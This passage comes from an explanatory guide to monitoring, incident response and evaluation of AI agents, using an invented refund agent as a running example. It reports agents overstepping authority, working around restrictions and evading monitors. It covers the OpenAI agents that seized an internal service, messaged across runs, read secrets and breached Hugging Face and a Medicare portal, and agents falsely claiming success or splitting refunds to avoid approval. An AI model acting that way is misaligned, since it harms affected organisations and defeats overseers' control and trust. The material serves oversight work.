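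Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which content that the agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models without auto mode, so the test mostly measures the models' own resistance rather than the monitor's effect.

### Why an independent test found 81% false negatives

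*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that were clear in purpose but vague about the target or its extent. Its 128 prompts covered four tasks: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. One prompt was a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system contained the user's own items and similar ones that the agent had no authority to act on.

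The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of those and allowed 115, a false negative rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% arises because the classifier did not check every action. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. In the test, some of those files were lists of live jobs or stored objects, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 counted as misses. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, the false negative rate was still 70.3%.

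The rest of the gap probably arises because Ji and colleagues tested harder cases. Anthropic's 52 actions had all struck someone as overreach. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, and a classifier that never receives the results of tool calls often cannot tell whose job the agent is about to cancel. They attribute the difference to sensitivity to the workload, not to an error in Anthropic's measurement. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, found that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary when instructions were underspecified. Vague requests thus seem to make bad actions both more common and harder to recognise.

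The stress test also shows the effect of base rates. Auto mode's error rates were far worse than in Anthropic's data, yet 27 of its 49 blocks (55%) were right, compared with 29% in the refund calculation. More than half of the actions in the test were bad, so even a poor monitor was often right when it flagged one.

The 81% figure comes from a test that used one agent model, simulated tools and one run per prompt. A language model decided which actions were unauthorised, although a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the rate only to 79.6%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. The test shows that auto mode was unreliable on ambiguous requests at that time, but not how often such requests occur in ordinary work.

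The October study by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to think the weakness is not unique to one product. They compared auto mode with four other systems that judge actions from text. On a benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 19.7% ended in harm when the agent ran with no approval step. With the same agent, the rate was 14.8% under auto mode, the lowest of the five systems, and up to 18.8% under the others. However, the researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

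An operator can't use either 17% or 81% as the error rate for its own agent. The hypothetical retailer would need to test its monitor on its own refunds, including difficult cases such as a faulty item returned on day 31, and count every way the agent can move money.

### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

OpenAI reviews its staff's coding-agent sessions after they end. The agents can access some company systems and read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards, so mistakes could be serious. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that in March 2026 a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. The model assigned suspicious cases a category and a severity level and passed them to people.

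The monitor receives the full conversation, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's reasoning text, which is far more than auto mode's classifier receives. This gives it a better chance of identifying why an agent acted, but also exposes it to anything misleading in that text. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was outside its coverage.

In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, and many of those were tests by staff. Most of the problems it found involved agents that tried too hard to complete a task and worked around restrictions. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged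 the behaviour. Revising the wording made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

The absence of top-level alerts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Tarre reports that OpenAI admits it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI described that test as easier than real use in several respects.

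Some readers of OpenAI's account objected that if a model began to scheme, a monitor built on the same model might deliberately not report it. A researcher who works on the system agreed that this risk needs to be watched and measured, but argued that the most capable models are currently the best monitors on balance. He said that several monitors, including older models, review every trajectory, and that the misbehaviour seen so far comes mainly from an excessive focus on completing the task.

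The reply is reasonable for over-eager agents, since a monitor has no obvious reason to hide another agent's clumsy shortcut. It is less convincing for scheming, because older models from the same company may have learned similar flaws from similar training. Agreement among several of these monitors is therefore not fully independent evidence. A model from another developer would be a better check for shared flaws, but sending it internal code and conversations would create a confidentiality problem.

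The researcher also expected the monitors to detect any planned evasion, because the models' reasoning was still easy to read. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported, largely from adversarial tests, that reasoning text had become less dependable for monitoring in its newest models. An operator whose monitor relies on that text should therefore remeasure the monitor's error rates whenever the agent's model changes, and also run checks that use only the tool calls and their results.

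## Responding to an alert

An alert has no effect until software or a person acts on it. A pre-action check that refuses a tool call has already responded, at least to that call. A monitor that only raises alerts depends on someone who can judge them, stop the agent and tell the people the agent has affected.

### From a flag to an effect

The first step is to decide how serious the flag is. That depends on how much harm the agent could do before anyone steps in, whether anyone could undo it, and the monitor's confidence in the flag. In the invented example of the retailer's refund agent, a look-up of the wrong order can wait until morning, but four refunds for the same order within an hour need immediate attention because more may follow. The retailer should write down its severity levels in advance so that an on-call engineer doesn't have to invent them at 3 a.m.

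Severity determines who receives the alert and how quickly. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the intrusion spread over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The person who receives a serious alert needs the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone else. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, said in its technical report that it would clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart. Different people can hold these powers. The retailer could let any on-call engineer pause refunds but let only the head of returns restart them. A needless pause delays some customers' refunds by a few hours, while a premature restart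 could let the agent keep making bad payments.

Containment limits further harm, but it can destroy evidence. Rebuilding a server or deleting an account may wipe the files that show what the agent did. The retailer should copy the trace, the gateway's log and the payment provider's entries to storage that the agent can't change, and suspend any scheduled deletion of customer messages. If money is still leaving, the retailer should stop that first.

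The last step is to notify those affected. A wrong refund may affect only one customer. If the agent has misused another company's system, the operator needs to tell that company early, because it may hold evidence the operator lacks or may need to replace its own credentials.

### Options short of shutdown

Shutting down the whole agent would also stop it from answering customers' questions, which may have nothing to do with the fault. An operator that has prepared more limited measures is likely to act sooner, because a mistaken pause would disrupt less.

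| Measure | Effect on the invented refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval | The agent prepares refunds and a person releases them | At six minutes each, 1,000 refund decisions would take 100 hours a day |
| Lower the limit | Refunds above, say, $100 go to a person | Wrong refunds below $100 continue |
| Pause one tool | The agent still answers questions, but the gateway refuses refund calls | The agent may have another route to the payment provider |
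| Revoke a credential | The payment provider rejects every request that uses the agent's key | Other software with the same key stops too |
| Stop one run | The conversation that raised the flag ends | Other runs may have the same fault |
| Restore an earlier version | Version 3.1 replaces version 3.2 | It helps only if the new version caused the fault |

The right choice depends on how well the operator understands the problem. If the agent has misread the 30-day window, the retailer can require approval for returns after day 30 and leave the rest alone. If payments are going out and nobody knows why, revoking the credential is safer, because the payment provider enforces it whatever the agent does. The agent needs its own credential, however, because revoking a shared one also cuts off the other workloads that use it. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for one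 internal service, and had to remove it from new workloads in early July.

The operator should also rehearse each measure. After the incident, OpenAI began developing tools that would let responders quickly and conclusively halt evaluations across the company by agent, workload or task.

### How many flags a reviewer can handle

With auto mode's error rates and 20 bad calls a day, the refund agent's monitor would raise about 57 flags a day, or 867 with the first stage alone. The table assumes that a reviewer spends six minutes on each flag, reviews for six hours a day and recognises every bad call.

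| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 867 | 57 |
| Review time | about 87 hours | about 5.7 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 15 | 1 |
| Bad calls found with enough reviewers | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Bad calls found by one reviewer | 1.3 | 16.6 |

The more sensitive monitor is better only if the retailer hires people to read its output. One reviewer could read 60 of the 867 flags, or about 7%, and would find about 7% of the bad calls if nothing showed which flags to read first. Reading all 867 flags in six hours would leave 25 seconds for each.

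Even with 15 reviewers, the lower threshold is hard to justify here. It adds 81 hours of work a day to find two more bad calls, or about 39 hours for each one. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, catching a bad refund would cost about $1,170, while the refund itself can cost at most $500. A lower threshold could still be worthwhile for actions where one miss does far more harm, such as sending customers' records outside the company.

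The retailer can also reduce the urgent work by reviewing only refund flags right away and leaving the rest for later. Refund decisions make up a tenth of the agent's tool calls, so if flags were spread evenly, about six of the 57 would concern refunds. A person would need about 35 minutes on an average day to review those before the money was paid out. But if 30 refund flags arrived together after a holiday, one reviewer would need three hours to clear them.

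### What reviewers can follow

Six minutes is enough only if the reviewer can tell what happened. Passi and Singh's fieldwork in the fruit fly laboratory suggests what people can and can't see. In one task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". The lead researcher checked the work with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they didn't, he knew at once that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

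The same plot could not reliably reveal an error of a single video frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. Even then, the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible.

People are useful when they can compare a result with something they know well, but much less useful when a small, consistent error leaves the output looking normal. A reviewer at the invented retailer who sees "returned on day 47, limit 30" can spot the problem in seconds. If a time-zone fault made every return look one day earlier, a late return on day 31 would appear as day 30, and the reviewer would probably approve it. An automated test with known dates would be a better way to find that fault.

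Passi and Singh report that even when everything is logged, users often can't work out why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy, partly because the evidence is scattered across plans, logs and memory. They add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. A reviewer who must decide during a run would have a harder job than the laboratory team, which examined its agents after they had finished.

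Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a failure that others shaped. The retailer would create one if it named a returns clerk as the agent's overseer, added 57 flags a day to a full workload and gave the clerk no way to pause refunds. The clerk could notice the fault but couldn't prevent the next payment. Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its trace, escalate a concern or contest a result, and to give those people time and training. They base this advice on observation and argument rather than a measured comparison.

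### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The monitor had worked, raising an alert two weeks before the agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Staff may have seen the alert as less serious because it came during a hacking test, where people expect signs of hacking. Rating severity by target rather than by type of activity would have been more useful here, because the agents were using an internal service that was not part of their task. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But hindsight also makes the signal look clearer than it was, and any judgement of the staff's decision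 should depend partly on how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed.

On 5 July, after the internal service had failed, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses they had found. This response was much stronger, but incident leaders didn't yet appreciate that agents in separate runs had been exchanging messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again the next day. So if OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June but restarted it without understanding the cause, it might only have delayed the intrusion.

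Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system in which language models sort security signals. The company removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. When it disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

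Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. At six minutes per action, a person would need 1,760 hours to review them all, or 628 hours to review one from each cluster. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so a reviewer would have spent most of that time on failed actions.

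Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log contained real attack material, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Any operator that plans to use a language model in an investigation should check beforehand that the model will accept this kind of evidence.

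At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI realised on 20 July that it and Hugging Face were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Without the preserved files, the link might have taken longer to find.

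In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six software environments that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first blocked all outbound network access from the affected type of workload. It publicly disclosed its role on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the intrusion.

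### OpenAI's new response target

The agents had run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure their full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI applied auto-review to records of some of the runs. Auto-review is a production system in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

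This is reasonable evidence that the actions were recognisable, but weaker evidence that auto-review would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI tested its own product on runs it already knew contained dangerous actions, and the agents had no chance to react to a refusal. The result also gives little indication of how many acceptable actions the system would have flagged.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The change in what staff must do is probably more important, because an earlier warning alone would not have been enough. The company had a warning on 27 June, and the run continued although nobody had shown that the alert was false. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that one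 of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If OpenAI had met both limits on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03. The log of events puts the reading of the 956 secrets at 14:43, so a pause that took effect immediately would have come before it. But the limits are goals and expectations, and OpenAI was still building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

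The same default would be practical for the invented retailer only if it applied to few alerts. One reviewer can clear five flags in 30 minutes, so a sixth flag in the same half-hour would pause refunds even if all six were false. The retailer could limit the default to alerts about repeated payments or use of the payment key outside the gateway.

### Notice in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August, eight weeks after the access.

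OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, after another four weeks. The company may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had done, but a provisional warning would have let the government begin its own checks in August.

The notice was then delayed further. OpenAI had emailed it to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the breach.

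The known harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The delays would have been much more serious if the agent had taken personal data or working passwords, because the people affected could not have protected themselves for 12 weeks.

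An operator can remove some of these delays before an incident. The hypothetical retailer could keep a list of named contacts at its payment provider and bank, ask them to acknowledge any warning, and phone them if they don't reply within an hour. The first message needs to include only the time of the incident, the accounts involved, what the retailer has stopped and whom to call.

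## Scoring an agent's decisions and testing the scorer

To measure how often an agent decides wrongly, an operator has to score a sample drawn from all its decisions, including those that raised no alert, because monitors check for only some kinds of mistake. The operator also has to test the scorer, since code checks, language models and people all make errors.

### The result, the decision and the path

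An operator can score the outcome of a run, a single decision within it, or the trajectory, which is the path the agent took. Scoring the outcome means checking the final result, such as whether the right customer has the right amount of money. The fair test of a decision, such as whether to approve a return, is whether it was right given the facts the agent had. Scoring the trajectory means checking whether the rules allowed each step and whether the agent left out a required one.

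An agent can reach the right result by forbidden means. Suppose, in the invented example, that a customer returns a $700 coat on day 10 and is due a full refund. The refund agent sends two payments of $350 to stay under its $500 limit. It was right to approve the return, and the customer has the right amount, but the agent has avoided the approval that the retailer requires for large refunds. A check on the total would pass this run. The same shortcut would lose the retailer money if the next claim were a fraud that a person would have recognised.

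A sound decision can also have a bad result. If the warehouse recorded a day-47 return as day 17, the agent would be right to approve it on the facts it had. The retailer would lose money, but it would need to fix the warehouse's data rather than the agent.

Scores based only on results can hide many violations. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They then checked whether the agent in each successful run had also followed the policy, done what it claimed to have done, and told the customer the truth. Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. The violations varied widely in seriousness, from breaking an eligibility rule to leaving a customer's question unanswered. A GPT-5 judge identified them, so its errors also affect the figures.

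In long tasks, scoring each step can show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A judge has to identify the subgoal each step pursues, then decide whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress towards it.

But an operator can define the permitted path too narrowly. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure and tested a rule that the agent must use its tools in a fixed sequence. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the customer's order twice instead of reading the policy, and it flagged none of the correct scripted runs. When a language model controlled the agent, however, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that a broader checker had accepted. Some of the 27 may have contained real faults, but a rule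 this strict can also reject a harmless change in sequence. The invented retailer would probably do better to require certain checks before a payment and leave the rest of the sequence open.

### Tests before release and samples of live work

Before releasing an agent, an operator can run it on prepared cases with known answers. The operator can reuse these cases for each new version and include rare or dangerous situations without anyone losing money. The invented retailer's set should contain refund requests that should be refused as well as ones that should be approved, because otherwise an agent that approved everything would get a perfect score. The retailer can turn a bad decision it finds in live work into a new test case.

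Each case needs several runs, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the study by Cao and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its runs on the retail tasks. It succeeded at least once in four attempts on 92% of the tasks, but in all four attempts on only 58%. For refunds, the 58% figure matters most, because customers with the same claim should get the same answer. If the agent had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on only 39% of them, so a smaller group of difficult tasks probably accounts for many of the failures.

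Scoring live work shows how the agent handles real requests, which may not resemble the prepared cases. But nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a reviewer has to work it out from the record, sometimes after waiting for a fact such as the condition of a returned item.

A random sample of live decisions gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong. A sample drawn from complaints, alerts and large refunds will find more mistakes, but its error rate is a poor guide to the error rate among other decisions. The retailer needs both samples and should report them separately. Random sampling is especially weak at finding rare problems. If 2 of the 1,000 refund decisions in a day were seriously wrong, a random sample of 50 would have less than a 10% chance of including either one.

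### Code checks, automated judges and experts

A code check applies a fixed rule to the record of a decision. Like such a rule in a monitor, it is consistent and takes little compute, but it can't assess a customer's account of how an item broke. An automated judge can read that account, though it may give a different verdict on another day. Experts are best at setting the standard and resolving unclear cases, but they are too slow to score every decision.

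*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on 1,302 runs by agents using websites. A team of six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures. When a second expert relabelled one agent's runs on one set of tasks, the two labels matched 89.3% of the time, so even expert labels contain some error.

The code checks that came with the tasks were strict. They passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, though experts agreed with 83.8% of their passes. For example, one check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The 12 automated judges were more lenient. The most precise judge passed 83.1% of the runs that experts considered successful, and experts agreed with 69.8% of its passes.

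These errors can change which agent looks better. The table shows the success rates of two agents on one set of tasks, WebArena.

| Agent's model | Experts | Automated judge | Code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The experts rated the GPT-4o agent higher, but the judge and the code checks ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent first. The judge overrated both agents and the code checks underrated both, and each was further off for one agent than for the other. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current judges may do better, but the reversal shows why a high score from an untested scorer is weak evidence for choosing an agent.

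A rubric is a list of the questions that a scorer must answer. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than "was this refund handled well?", and they let the operator give each question to the cheapest method that can answer it. The invented retailer could use this rubric:

| Question | Evidence | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the choice to pay or refuse correct under the policy then in force? | Purchase and return dates, policy version | Code check |
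| If the 30-day limit did not settle the matter, did a listed exception apply, such as a faulty item? | Customer's messages, photographs, warehouse report | Automated judge, then an expert if unclear |
| Did the total paid match the item's price, less any fee? | Order, payment provider's entries | Code check |
| Did the agent confirm the customer's identity, open the policy and obtain any required approval before paying? | Order and times of the tool calls | Code check |
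| Does the record support every statement in the reply to the customer? | Reply, results of the tool calls | Automated judge |

Each answer is "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "cannot tell". A decision counts as right only if no answer is "no", and an expert reviews any "cannot tell". The $480 refund on day 47 fails the first question, and the $700 coat fails the fourth. The retailer shouldn't average the answers, because a polite and accurate reply doesn't make up for a payment that broke the rules.

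### Testing a judge against human labels

To test a judge, experts label a sample of decisions without seeing its verdicts, and the operator compares their labels with those verdicts. A single agreement rate is not enough, because a judge can be less reliable when it fails an answer than when it passes one. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, reports that its judge agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 answers to rubric questions. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes (94%) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80%). On questions about safety, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. An operator that acted automatically on every safety fail from this judge would therefore often act on a mistake, although 17 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

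To correct a judge's overall score, the operator needs both the share of right decisions that the judge passes (*s*) and the share of wrong decisions that it fails (*t*). In the terms used for monitors, the false positive rate is 1 − *s* and the false negative rate is 1 − *t*. Many studies of judges use the words the other way round, with "positive" for a successful run, so it is worth checking which meaning a vendor uses.

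Let *r* be the true share of right decisions and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge passes *s* of the right decisions and 1 − *t* of the wrong ones, so:

*p* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

If the invented retailer's judge passes 90% of a day's 1,000 refund decisions, with *s* = 0.98 and *t* = 0.60, the true share of right decisions is 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%.

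| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 845 | 17 | 862 |
| Wrong decisions | 55 | 83 | 138 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judge marks 100 decisions as wrong when there are about 138 wrong decisions. If the retailer reviewed only those 100, it would miss the 55 wrong decisions that the judge passed.

Statisticians developed this correction for imperfect tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that an uncorrected score tends to be too high when the agent is poor and too low when it is very good. With the retailer's judge, the uncorrected score is too high whenever fewer than about 95% of decisions are right.

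The formula can also sometimes reveal that its inputs are wrong. This judge should pass between 40% and 98% of decisions, however often the agent is right. If it passed 99%, the formula would give an impossible 102%. Unless that was due to chance, the retailer would know that its values for *s* and *t* no longer held. If *s* + *t* equals 1, the judge passes right and wrong decisions equally often, so its score can't be used to estimate how often the agent is right.

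### The uncertainty from a small labelled sample

In practice, *s* and *t* are estimates. Suppose the retailer's experts had labelled only 50 right decisions, of which the judge passed 49, and 50 wrong ones, of which it failed 30. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98% for the true share of right decisions. The day could have had anywhere from about 19 to 206 wrong decisions, so the retailer should report the interval along with the 86%.

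Most of that uncertainty comes from *s*, even though the judge is much better at passing right decisions than at failing wrong ones. Right decisions are so common that a small error in *s* affects hundreds of them. For this judge, Lee and colleagues' rule suggests labelling about twice as many right decisions as wrong ones. Labelling 200 right and 100 wrong decisions narrows the interval to between 81% and 92%, if *s* and *t* stay the same.

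If 14% of decisions are wrong, experts would need to label more than 700 random decisions to find 100 wrong ones. They couldn't reduce this work by labelling only the decisions the judge failed, because every wrong decision they found would be one the judge had caught, and *t* would come out at 100%. The retailer could plant known errors instead, though these may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones.

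With a judge this weak, the correction may not be the best use of the experts' time. The table compares three ways to use 300 labels in the invented example.

| Use of 300 expert labels | 95% interval for right decisions |
|---|---|
| Measure *s* and *t* on 200 right and 100 wrong decisions, then correct the judge's score | 81% to 92% |
| Label 300 random decisions and ignore the judge | 82% to 90% |
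| Label all 100 decisions that the judge failed and a random 200 that it passed | 83% to 89% |

For a single day, the third method gives the narrowest interval, because it uses the judge to direct the experts to the decisions most likely to be wrong. With the first method, the retailer can reuse *s* and *t* on later days even if the share of right decisions changes, for instance when many late returns arrive after a holiday. The second and third methods need new labels each time.

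Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate than people alone could with the same number of labels. On a benchmark that was easier to judge, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to help.

Reusing *s* and *t* assumes that the judge still makes the same errors at the same rates, but a new version of the agent can change those rates. Suppose version 3.3 of the invented agent also scores 90%, but writes more persuasive explanations, so the judge fails only 40% of its wrong decisions. The true share of right decisions would be 79%, not 86%, and the raw scores would show no difference between the versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one labelled sample for several models by default. It also recommends reporting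 whether the score is corrected, the size of the labelled sample, the values of *s* and *t*, and what the confidence interval covers.

### What judges miss in agent trajectories

A judge's performance depends heavily on what it can read. Mohammadi's refund desk is a useful test because a customer who gets a refund sees the same reply whether or not the agent ran the required eligibility check. The study generated 100 correct runs from a script and 300 runs with one planted fault each. It compared the judge's verdict on a faulty run with its verdict on the same run without the fault.

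One judge, a fairly small open model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in each of four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often. For these faults, *s* + *t* was therefore 1, meaning the judge did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. It also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs.

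Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults in those four categories and none of the 100 correct runs. But a hundred runs can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

The step-checking judge, however, missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies in 50 runs, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. It caught one of the four wordings in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A retailer would therefore need a separate check of the reply, like the last question in the rubric. Taking the majority verdict of three samples from the same model tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the samples usually missed the same faults. A monitor and a judge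 built on the same model could share errors in the same way.

When a language model drove the agent for 60 runs in this study, the rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops, so tests with planted faults can make a judge look better than it is. Mohammadi also reran the reply-only judge on newer software with the same model and instructions, and it gave the same verdict as before on only 289 of 400 runs. The retailer should therefore retest its judge after any update, even one that seems unrelated to judging.

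Real agents also make false claims that can mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of eight models on a newer version of τ-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. These "false successes" made up 47% of failures in the retail tasks and 45% in the airline tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system. The difference suggests that independent checks help, though it comes from one setting that also differed in other ways.

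Advani tested five judge models with five sets of instructions, measuring the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence. Lù and colleagues observed the same weakness when an agent claimed, after several failed attempts, to have applied a search filter and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

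Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns, and it reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. The classifier needs labelled failures from the same kind of work. The judges included several older models, so newer ones may narrow the gap with the classifier. For refunds, a code check against the payment provider's list would work better than either the classifier or a model judge.

Other results suggest that a more elaborate or powerful judge is not always better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents that operated smartphones. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, and pairs who labelled the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models, and the 30 judges were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate. A simple method that used the agent's actions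 and a selection of screenshots was the most accurate with three models and close to the best with the other two.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of the measures they examined, balanced accuracy (the average of *s* and *t*) best predicted how closely a judge could estimate an agent's success rate. The share of a judge's passes that were correct, which is the main measure in AgentRewardBench, had no predictive value. A judge can do well on that measure by passing only the most obvious successes, but it will then underestimate the agent's success rate.

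*iOSWorld* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 128 labelled runs of a phone agent. Larger judges, and judges from the same family as the agent's model, agreed with people no better than the original judge did. GPT-5.4 did worse because it rejected too many successful runs. Operators should therefore choose a judge by testing it on their own agent's decisions rather than by the model's general reputation.

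### When code checks are wrong

A person has to decide what a code check tests, even though the check can look more objective than a judge. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real programming problems. An agent receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 after assigning three engineers to review each of 1,699 problems and removing faulty ones.

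Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description did not require. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different name failed.
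- In 26, the tests covered extra features that the description left out.
- The other 7 had various problems.

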